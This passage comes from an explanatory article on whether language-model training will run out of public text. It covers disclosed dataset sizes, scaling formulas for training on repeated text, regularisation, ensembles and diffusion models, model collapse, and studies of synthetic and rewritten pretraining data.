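| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | over 35 | 100 |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling | July 2026 | 45, including images, audio and video | 108 |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | November 2026 | 17 | 144 |

Qwen3's dataset was exactly on the trend and Llama 4 Scout's was slightly above it. Growth then slowed to about 10% a year, with the size of the largest disclosed dataset rising from 40 to 45 trillion tokens in 15 months. Both totals include material other than text. By April 2026, DeepSeek's dataset was well under half the size the trend implied.

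When training runs would use up public text now depends mainly on whether datasets resume growing. If they grew 2.4-fold a year from Inkling's 45 trillion tokens, they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion in autumn 2028, close to the original forecast. At 10% a year, they would take about 20 years. The stock may also be growing by up to 10% a year, in which case datasets growing at that slower rate might never catch up.

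### What the token counts include

These figures usually count the tokens a model processed, which can include repeated text and synthetic text, meaning text written by other models. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the *K2-Horizon* corpus are synthetic, leaving about 12 trillion from other sources. Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens came from a collection that included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Both models may have learned from less human writing than Llama 3 did in 2024. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining, but it repeated some of its sources.

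Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model designed to do well in Korean, describes a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens. Its tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and the other tokenizers in its comparison would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. This difference of about 20% is small next to the gap between 32 and 86 trillion. But the counts also include repeated and synthetic text, so the use of fresh human writing has fallen even further behind the trend than the table suggests.

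Few developers disclose enough to separate these ingredients. Of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman audited, only two adequately described the languages in the data, and only three adequately described the subjects. DeepSeek's releases initially met six of the audit's 24 criteria, but the latest met only three. Willison found almost nothing of interest in Inkling's data documentation.

### Why the closed laboratories may differ

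The table is a fair test of the historical trend but a poor test of the formula, which applies to the largest training runs. Most of the newer models in the table are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. Only those active parameters count towards training computation. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 49 billion:

6 × 49 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^12 ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

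That is about a quarter of the compute Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. That model had 405 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, LongCat-2.0 and Inkling each took about 10^25 FLOP. None of the developers in the table has disclosed a training run as large as those in the forecast.

Developers already train these models on a lot of text relative to the computation they use. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 650 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft AI says its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000. It treats 100 to 200 as close to optimal for its architecture, well above the 20 in the original formula. If the same is true of other mixture-of-experts models, the forecast underestimates how much text is needed to make the best use of a given amount of computation.

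The difference is large for the biggest laboratories. Mohri and colleagues cite a largest known training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of that went into pretraining, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would require about 41 trillion tokens. At Microsoft AI's ratio of 500 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, the same run would use between 200 and 290 trillion, nearly the whole effective stock. A closed laboratory could therefore already be close to the limit, or far from it if it chose a larger model.

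### Why disclosed datasets stopped growing

The most obvious explanation is that developers are running short of good text. *Kimi K2* describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited and argues that models therefore need to learn more from each token. An experiment at Microsoft AI shows how such a shortage might appear in practice. Researchers trained two models on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science and mathematics and the other with extra code. The first predicted scientific text better early in training, but the second overtook it about halfway through.

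Microsoft AI suspects that the cause was two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8% of the first mixture and 0.3% of the second. A model can apparently learn all it can from such sources long before a large run ends. Microsoft AI also found that repetitive data harms larger models more, so this kind of shortage should get worse as models grow.

But developers have not run out of text in general. The indexed web has roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, nearly three times as many as Qwen3 was trained on. Some developers also trained their largest model on less text than they had available. *K2-Horizon*, by a university team, pretrained three smaller models and a mid-sized mixture of experts on 22 trillion tokens, but its flagship on only 15.1 trillion. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick on 22 trillion tokens and the smaller Scout on 40 trillion. These choices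 suggest that computation or time was scarcer than text.

Better data may also have reduced the need for more of it. Microsoft AI reports that careful work on data quality mattered for its results, as well as quantity. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced on its Kimi website that its K3 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scaled about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. It credited this partly to better data recipes, but didn't separate their effect from that of other changes. Better selection can't fully explain the stall either, since a developer who finds a good way to select text would normally want more of the text it selects. Strict selection also shrinks the supply, so a developer who says that quality matters more than quantity may be describing a shortage of good text.

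The stall also fits a shift in spending towards later stages of training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The *K2-Horizon* team, for instance, trained a separate version of its flagship for each of five kinds of task and then merged them. Computation used this way is not available for pretraining. Under the formula, a developer whose pretraining budget stays flat needs no more text, even if its total spending rises.

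Limited pretraining budgets probably explain most of the stall among the developers who disclose their figures. At 650 tokens per active parameter, more text of the same kind adds little unless the model grows too. Some kinds of text do seem scarce, such as varied and advanced scientific writing. Scarcity may be the main limit for a laboratory with 50 times DeepSeek's computation, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

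### Claims that data had peaked

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a leading AI conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that pretraining as people knew it would end because computation kept growing while there was only one internet. This was premature as a statement about dataset sizes. The largest disclosed text dataset at the time, used for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had 18 trillion tokens, and the company doubled that size within five months.

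Sutskever's prediction looks more accurate for the period after that. Disclosed training-set sizes levelled off in spring 2025, and developers turned to alternatives he had named, including synthetic data and longer reasoning. But pretraining has not ended. Developers in 2026 still began by pretraining on 15 to 45 trillion tokens, and the levelling-off doesn't show that they had run out of internet text.

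Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, went further in January 2025, saying that AI training had used up essentially all of human knowledge during 2024 and that synthetic data was the only way to add to it. The evidence is against both claims. Qwen2.5's training set was less than a fifth of the usable text on the indexed web. Microsoft AI later assembled 30 trillion tokens for a training run from human-made text alone. Some of that text was licensed or repeated, and the company used its own crawler, which obeys robots.txt. Musk's first claim would be easier to defend if he meant only the best books and papers, or if xAI had used far more text than anyone has disclosed.

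Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a more careful estimate in 2023, putting the chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI systems at about 10%. No such stall had occurred by December 2026, but that would have been the likely outcome whether the true risk was 2%, 10% or 30%, so it is little evidence for or against his figure. The risk remains because computation is still growing. One forecast that Mohri and colleagues cite implies a training run of about 10^29 FLOP in 2030. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need nearly 580 trillion tokens, well above the central estimate of the effective stock.

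## Training on the same text many times

A training run that needed 580 trillion tokens could make almost six passes over the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens of the indexed web. Researchers call each full pass an epoch. Most developers of large language models used to train for only one epoch because fresh text was plentiful. How long public text lasts depends partly on how much models still learn from repeated text.

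### Why a second pass teaches less

Suppose the training text includes a report of a football match. On the first pass, the report helps the model learn English sentence structure and the style of sports reporting, which also helps it predict other pages. By the second pass, the model predicts those patterns fairly well, so a larger share of its remaining error comes from details specific to that report, such as an attendance of 31,417. As training reduces that error, the model increasingly memorises such details.

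Memorising becomes overfitting when it makes the model worse on text outside its training data. The parameters that store the attendance figure also affect predictions about other pages, so fitting one page exactly can distort those predictions. Researchers detect this by testing the model on text they held out of training. When a model overfits, its error keeps falling on the training text but rises on the held-out text. Larger models overfit sooner on the same text because they can memorise more of it.

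### The 2023 formula

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a constant estimated at about 15. At that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. The effective data replaces the token count in the single-pass scaling law.

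For 10 trillion distinct tokens read four times, R is 3:

10 + 10 × 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 37 trillion effective tokens

For forty passes, R is 39:

10 + 10 × 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15)) ≈ 149 trillion effective tokens

| Passes | Trillions of tokens processed | Trillions of effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 |
| 16 | 160 | 105 |
| 40 | 400 | 149 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 160 |

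Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much fresh text. Forty passes over 10 trillion tokens take as much computation as one pass over 400 trillion fresh tokens, but are worth well under half as much. However many times a text is repeated, it is worth at most 16 times its length in fresh text. This ceiling is far above the fivefold limit that Epoch AI set on its allowance for repetition.

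The formula's best support comes from the largest model. When trained on 44 billion tokens four times, its error was only 0.5% higher than when it was trained once on 178 billion fresh tokens. But the formula can't describe overfitting, because its predicted error never rises with another pass. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that some models, including those that made 44 passes, got worse partway through training.

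### When more passes do harm

Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D counts every token the model reads, including repeats, so another pass still lowers the data term. The last term rises with each repeat, and faster for a large model (N) with little distinct text (U). P is a fitted constant. The researchers trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The new formula explained 95% of the variation in error among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula.

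With this penalty, additional passes improve the model only up to a point, after which they make it worse. According to the fitted constants, a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million distinct tokens does best after about eight passes.

The two formulas also give different optimal model sizes and numbers of passes. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes. The version of the new formula with four fitted constants, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger one had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model, so lower is better.

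They traced the disagreement to constants that the 2023 study borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues. These constants fitted the study's own single-pass runs poorly. When the constants are fitted to those runs instead, the 2023 formula also favours larger models and fewer passes.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of distinct text is fixed, but not necessarily when it grows with model size. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) first trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion distinct tokens. The best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed at about 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

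A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text in the main set of runs. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten when they trained on 300. Computer code could be repeated less than prose, probably because code is more predictable. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row was far worse than going through the whole dataset before starting again.

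Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much more pessimistic about repeating data at larger scales. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion distinct tokens. In their fit, R* shrinks as model size or the number of distinct tokens per parameter grows. They conclude that four passes suit models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that fewer suit larger models or datasets.

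Chai and Xiong attribute part of the disagreement to method. They compared each repeated run with measured runs on fresh text, while Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted curve. Where that curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fit causes a large error in the estimated value of a repeat. But Qin and colleagues tuned their settings to limit overfitting and Chai and Xiong did not, so neither study is clearly more reliable.

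The 8.7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is a rough test of the two newer formulas because it is far larger than the models used to fit them. The constants from Qin and colleagues predict that four passes would raise its error by about 2% compared with fresh text, four times the measured 0.5%. The simple penalty from Lovelace and colleagues predicts about 0.6%. This is only one run, on different text, but it suggests that the most pessimistic formula overstates how much more repetition hurts larger models.

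*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning than training a language model, the first few passes over a dataset are worth almost as much as fresh data, and larger datasets can be usefully repeated more times. Language models may not behave the same way.

### Regularisation and ensembles

The limits above depend on how developers train their models. Regularisation is any technique that discourages a model from fitting details too closely. The most common one, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a pattern fades unless the text keeps reinforcing it. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from its usual value of 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. It also made single-pass training worse, so it helps only when a developer has a lot of computation relative to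 text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best possible result from a fixed amount of text with no limit on computation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens and checked the results with up to 1.6 billion tokens. With ordinary settings, error eventually rose as they added parameters or passes through the text. With up to 32 times the usual weight decay, error kept falling as models grew, but levelled off towards a limit. They compared methods by this limit, which estimates the error each method would reach with unlimited computation.

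They also used ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately from different random starting points. Averaging the models' predictions helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns and makes different mistakes.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest error (nats) | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with ordinary weight decay | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
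| Ensembles, unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The ordinary models were already trained for the best number of passes, so these gains add to those from repetition. The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Training it with their usual ensemble settings took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as a single pass by a model of the size the Chinchilla rule recommends.

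They also tested ensembles on a larger, existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, by training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly better than one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens with the default settings (39.2%). Repetition contributed little to this result. One copy trained on the 4 billion tokens with the default settings scored 30.6%. Using smaller batches added 3.9 points, repeating the text added 1.3, and using eight copies added 4.8.

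*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose these settings for a limited budget. The researchers trained models with 30 million to 398 million parameters on 25 million to 400 million distinct tokens and fitted formulas for the best learning rate and weight decay. The best weight decay rises with model size and the number of passes, and falls as the amount of text grows.

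With 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe of fixed settings and a single model reached its lowest error, 3.35 nats, at 10^19 FLOP, and more computation raised the error. Baron and colleagues reached 3.27 with the same computation and under 3.20 with ten times as much, a 14% lower perplexity than the earlier recipe's best. Better settings alone only delayed the rise in error. When they also used ensembles, error kept falling up to the largest budget they tried, 12 times that of the runs on which they based their formulas.

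*q0* (2026) takes repetition further by training two copies of a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens for 128 passes each. It saves a version after every second pass and combines the best of the 128 saved versions. Theorists have begun to study such methods. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives, for a simplified model of learning, when to stop training and how the best stopping point depends on the number of models combined.

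### Masked text and diffusion models

Another way to vary repeated text is to hide part of it. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked. With parts of the passage missing, the model can't rely on an exact memory of it and has to learn more general patterns.

The researchers trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens, using strong weight decay throughout. Masking lowered the error at every size, by 0.03 nats for the largest model. They estimate that this improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The largest reported gain on a test was from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, which is less impressive than it looks because guessing would get 50%.

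To make that estimate, Xu and colleagues needed a formula that links model size and data size:

error = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

In the Chinchilla law, doubling the text lowers the error by the same amount for every model. In the researchers' formula, extra text helps a large model more than a small one that can't absorb it, which matches what they observed. They fitted both formulas to runs with up to 300 million tokens and then predicted runs with 400 million. Their formula's predictions were typically off by 0.006 nats, and the Chinchilla law's by 0.031.

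Diffusion language models train mainly by filling in randomly masked tokens using the text on both sides, whereas ordinary language models predict each token from those before it. Each pass masks different tokens, so the model gets a different prediction task each time it sees the same page.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens. It estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for ordinary ones, and found that up to 100 passes were almost as good as fresh text for diffusion models. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar advantage on a larger dataset. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for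 about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, overtook an ordinary model trained in the same way. Adding noise during training improved the ordinary models, but they still performed worse than the diffusion models.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes this explanation. It attributes most of the advantage to the random removal of tokens and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with enough regularisation. Xu and colleagues tested the point directly with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

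| Kind of model | Error with ordinary weight decay | Error with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's advantage disappears once both models have strong weight decay. The diffusion model's figures are upper limits on its true error, so the last column is closer to a tie than a win for the ordinary model. Diffusion's advantage in the earlier comparisons seems to have come mostly from too little regularisation in the ordinary models. Nobody in this dispute has repeated the 10-billion-token Python comparison with strong weight decay, so diffusion may still have an advantage on larger datasets or on code. Diffusion models can also need up to 16 times as much computation to match ordinary ones on fresh text.

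### What carries over to the largest runs

The usable text on the indexed web is more than 2,000 times the 44 billion tokens that the 8.7-billion-parameter model read four times, and a million times the 100 million tokens in many of the newer experiments. Formulas that agree on small runs give wildly different answers at the scale of Llama 3:

| Formula | Prediction for more passes over Llama 3's text |
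|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Always helps, up to 16 times the text |
| Lovelace and colleagues, one constant | Best after about 15 passes |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four constants | Best after two or three passes |
| The same, with strong weight decay | Best after almost 40 passes |
| Qin and colleagues | Unlimited passes are worth about 20% more text |

The formula from Xu and colleagues has the same problem. It implies that an unlimited model trained on 100 trillion tokens would have an error of about 0.8 nats, while the curves from Kim and colleagues level off near 1.9 however much text there is. None of these formulas is reliable this far beyond the measurements, so the direct measurements are a better guide.

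Those measurements support a moderate allowance for repetition. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, five passes make a dataset worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times its size, and ten passes make it worth 5.5 times. By Chai and Xiong's findings, the five-pass figure applies at about 20 tokens per parameter and the ten-pass figure at about 300. Developers now often train on several hundred tokens per active parameter, which favours the ten-pass figure. But DeepSeek-V4 has only about 20 tokens per parameter if one counts all its parameters, and it isn't clear whether the active or total count matters for overfitting.

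Galactica, a much larger model with 120 billion parameters, made just over four passes through its training text, and its error on text held out of training fell throughout. Its developers did not compare it with a model trained on fresh text, so the result shows that repetition helped but not by how much.

For the largest training runs, repetition could therefore plausibly multiply the effective supply of text by two to five, with about three as a middle value. 100 trillion distinct tokens would then be equivalent to 200 to 500 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion already includes an allowance of this size, so ordinary repetition doesn't postpone the date when Epoch expects a shortage.

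Ensembles and strong regularisation could add to this, but they need far more computation per token of text. By a rule of thumb from Baron and colleagues, training two models becomes better than training one when the compute budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, this threshold is about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 50 times the computation of the 2030 training run projected in one forecast. For 1 trillion tokens, it is about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice that of the largest known run.

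These methods therefore look most useful for small, valuable collections, such as advanced scientific writing or the roughly one trillion usable tokens of public Chinese text. The gain there could be severalfold if the results from Kim and colleagues hold for datasets 600 times larger than the largest they tested. Even a further fivefold gain from all public text would delay a shortage by less than two years if demand returned to its historical growth.

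## Training on text written by models

Besides repeating text, a developer can train a model on text that another model has written. This can happen by accident, since roughly a quarter of web pages now contain some AI text. Developers also do it deliberately, by having a model reword human documents while keeping the content, or compose new ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on Yandex's Alice AI model, describes rewritten web pages as semi-synthetic data, and tasks and solutions that a model generates from scratch as fully synthetic. These practices carry quite different risks, and the best-known warning about synthetic data comes from experiments that don't closely resemble any of them.

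### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. They found that models first lose rare cases, and later their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

The researchers further trained a language model with 125 million parameters on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on.

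Training on the real articles cut the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). When later models were trained without any of the original text, the paper reports that performance fell by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This most likely means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since the first model's score was 34, not 20. The later models were therefore still much better than a model that had never been trained on the articles. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

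The sample outputs look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The use of beam search probably made this worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so the artificial text contained fewer unusual phrases than random sampling from the model would have produced.

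Rare cases can disappear even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose that one document in a collection of 1,000 mentions a certain village. A model learns that frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning the village. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on the new documents, a village that has dropped out of them can't return. A village that remains can appear one or more times, and it could still drop out in the next round.

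| Generations | Chance of losing a village mentioned once | Chance of losing a village mentioned ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

Shumailov and colleagues prove that this process eventually makes every document identical. Starting with 1,000 different documents, that would take about 2,000 generations on average, so the early loss of rare cases is a more realistic worry.

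### Replacing old text or adding to it

Training on model-written text can make each generation of models worse when the new text replaces the previous training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with accumulating it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each model generate a new set of the same size, and either replaced the old set or added to it before training the next model. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the old set was replaced, but stayed level or fell when the sets accumulated.

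Accumulation also makes the training set larger, which alone could explain the difference. To check, the researchers ran a version in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. Error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original text matters.

They also derived the result mathematically for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data generated by the last. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation *i* adds error in proportion to 1/i², and

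1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The total error therefore has a ceiling however many generations follow.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the mathematical evidence. The models were tiny. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories used as real data, in simple English, so the stories contained few rare cases to lose. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

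Text on the web mostly accumulates. People have added AI text without deleting most of what was there, and Common Crawl keeps the pages it gathered before ChatGPT existed, so developers can always go back to them. But those pages don't cover events since 2022, and about half of new English articles are now written mostly by models. If models omit minor details of recent events, later models may have few other sources for them.

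But even new web text differs from the text in the collapse experiments. Many models produce it, and people choose which output to publish and often edit it. Repeated training on generated data also may not always do harm. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a theoretical model in which successive learners settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. This is a reason to doubt that collapse is universal, but the networks are much simpler than language models, so it is not evidence about the web.

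### Rewriting web pages

Developers who use synthetic text on purpose mostly rewrite existing pages. Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2024. They had a small model rewrite web pages, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and then trained models on a mixture of originals and rewrites. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by a researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, gives an example in which the source text states that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The rewrite keeps these facts but words them differently.

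Rewriting can help because it removes clutter and puts more content into each token. It also makes exact memorising less useful, since the same fact appears in different words. It can also change the text's style to match how people use models. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, less than 3% of web text is conversational, although chat is a major use of language models.

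DatologyAI trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Half was good web text, and the researchers varied the other half:

| Second half of the training text | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5% |
| Low-quality web pages | 45.6% |
| More good web text | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the text | 46.7% |
| Rewrites of low-quality pages | 48.6% |
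| Rewrites of the same good text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

In this comparison, rewriting text the model already had helped more than adding fresh human text. Rewriting also made poor pages useful. That could increase the supply of training text, because estimates of usable text exclude 60% to 90% of the deduplicated web.

In the best-known result from *BeyondWeb*, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens of rewritten web text matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web data, a 7.7-fold reduction. This overstates the effect of rewriting, because DatologyAI had selected good pages before rewriting them, while the ordinary data had little filtering. Compared with NVIDIA's synthetic dataset, the reduction was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI also sells this method as part of its product.

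Models can rewrite text cheaply. Tramel estimates that a model with 3 billion parameters can generate a billion tokens for $14 to $35. At that price, rewriting all 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web would cost $1.4 million to $3.5 million, so this method is limited by how much a model learns from the rewrites.

### Which mixtures help

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest independent test of mixing synthetic text into training data, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text was either rewritten web pages or new textbook chapters that a model composed from keywords.

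Models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same error as models trained on web text alone, at least for larger amounts of data. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with two thirds textbooks was also worse than web text alone, but a mixture with one third was better after about 20 billion tokens. That benefit seemed to shrink as models grew.

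Earlier theoretical work suggested that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse. Kang and colleagues found no such effect with rewritten pages, though the losses from model-written textbooks fit the prediction better. They tested only one round of generation, so their results can't show what happens after many rounds. Their web text was also unfiltered, which made it easier to improve by rewriting.

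Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used stronger web text for comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (April 2026). They generated over a trillion tokens to compare instructions, generators and sources. They usually tested each combination by training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half web text, and averaging its scores on 12 tests. The model trained on the best existing web dataset scored 13.8.

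The instruction given to the generator mattered most. Turning pages into mathematical word problems scored 15.3, and turning them into tables with a question scored 14.8. Summaries and Wikipedia-style rewrites scored about 13, which was lower than the web text. The generator's size mattered little, as one with 1 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues likewise found that a generator with 70 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion.

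Variety in training text seems to matter more than how well the model writing it follows instructions. When asked to write a problem and a solution, Alibaba's Qwen3 did both in all 1,000 sampled texts, while SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text were better. In a larger sample, over three quarters of Qwen3's texts began with the same word.

The two studies disagree about how much synthetic text is best. Kang and colleagues found an optimum of about 30% for rewritten pages, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores at 60% to 80%. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues measured error in predicting ordinary text, which favours training on ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues measured test scores. Rewriting pages as tables added almost 19 points on a reading comprehension test but lowered scores on a test of choosing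 the natural continuation of a passage, so some of the gain probably comes from practice with the format of the tests.

Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. They also confirmed that rewriting can make low-quality pages useful. Good text mixed with rewritten low-quality pages scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for good text alone and 8.8 for the low-quality pages unchanged. Rewriting the good text instead scored higher still, at 14.3.

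### Rewriting when text is scarce

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, May 2026) limited developers to a small collection of text, which none of the experiments above did. In their main tests, Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends and compared repeating that text with a method called SynPro.

SynPro starts by training a model on the original text and a set of rewrites until the model stops improving. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the generator that produces the rewrites, rewarding those that are well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model in its current state. The adjusted generator writes a new set, and the model continues training on the original text and all the rewrites so far.

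| Parameters | Distinct tokens | Fresh tokens that repetition was worth | Fresh tokens that SynPro was worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion |

SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition. If that ratio held for all the usable text on the web, it would postpone a shortage by one to two years, with demand growing at its historical rate. That is a large assumption, because the largest experiment used 1/25,000 of that text. The experiments also did not compare SynPro with ensembles, which can get much more out of repeated text.

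How useful the rewrites are also depends on the test. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% when trained with SynPro and 57.8% when trained with an equal amount of fresh web text, but the SynPro version was worse at continuing passages. These results are too mixed to conclude that rewriting is better than new human writing.

### Composing new text

Developers have more control over content when a model writes new text than when it rewrites existing text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding synthetic legal texts to a smaller model's pretraining data raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6% to 74.7%.

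In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models write 686,000 whole textbooks, totaling 32 billion tokens, from passages retrieved for each subject. Replacing the human-written books in a training mixture with these textbooks raised the average score on 28 tests by 1.09 points. The textbooks also beat separate rewrites of the same sources by 1.17 points. Cutting the textbooks into separate sections lowered the score by 1.02 points, so most of that advantage came from keeping each book whole.

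The most radical experiment uses no web text. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens made mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The source passages contain about 80 million tokens, roughly a thousandth as many as the dataset. One model writes many different questions for each passage, and another writes a chain of reasoning and an answer based on that passage and a related one. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that models trained on the data don't learn to answer everything with confidence.

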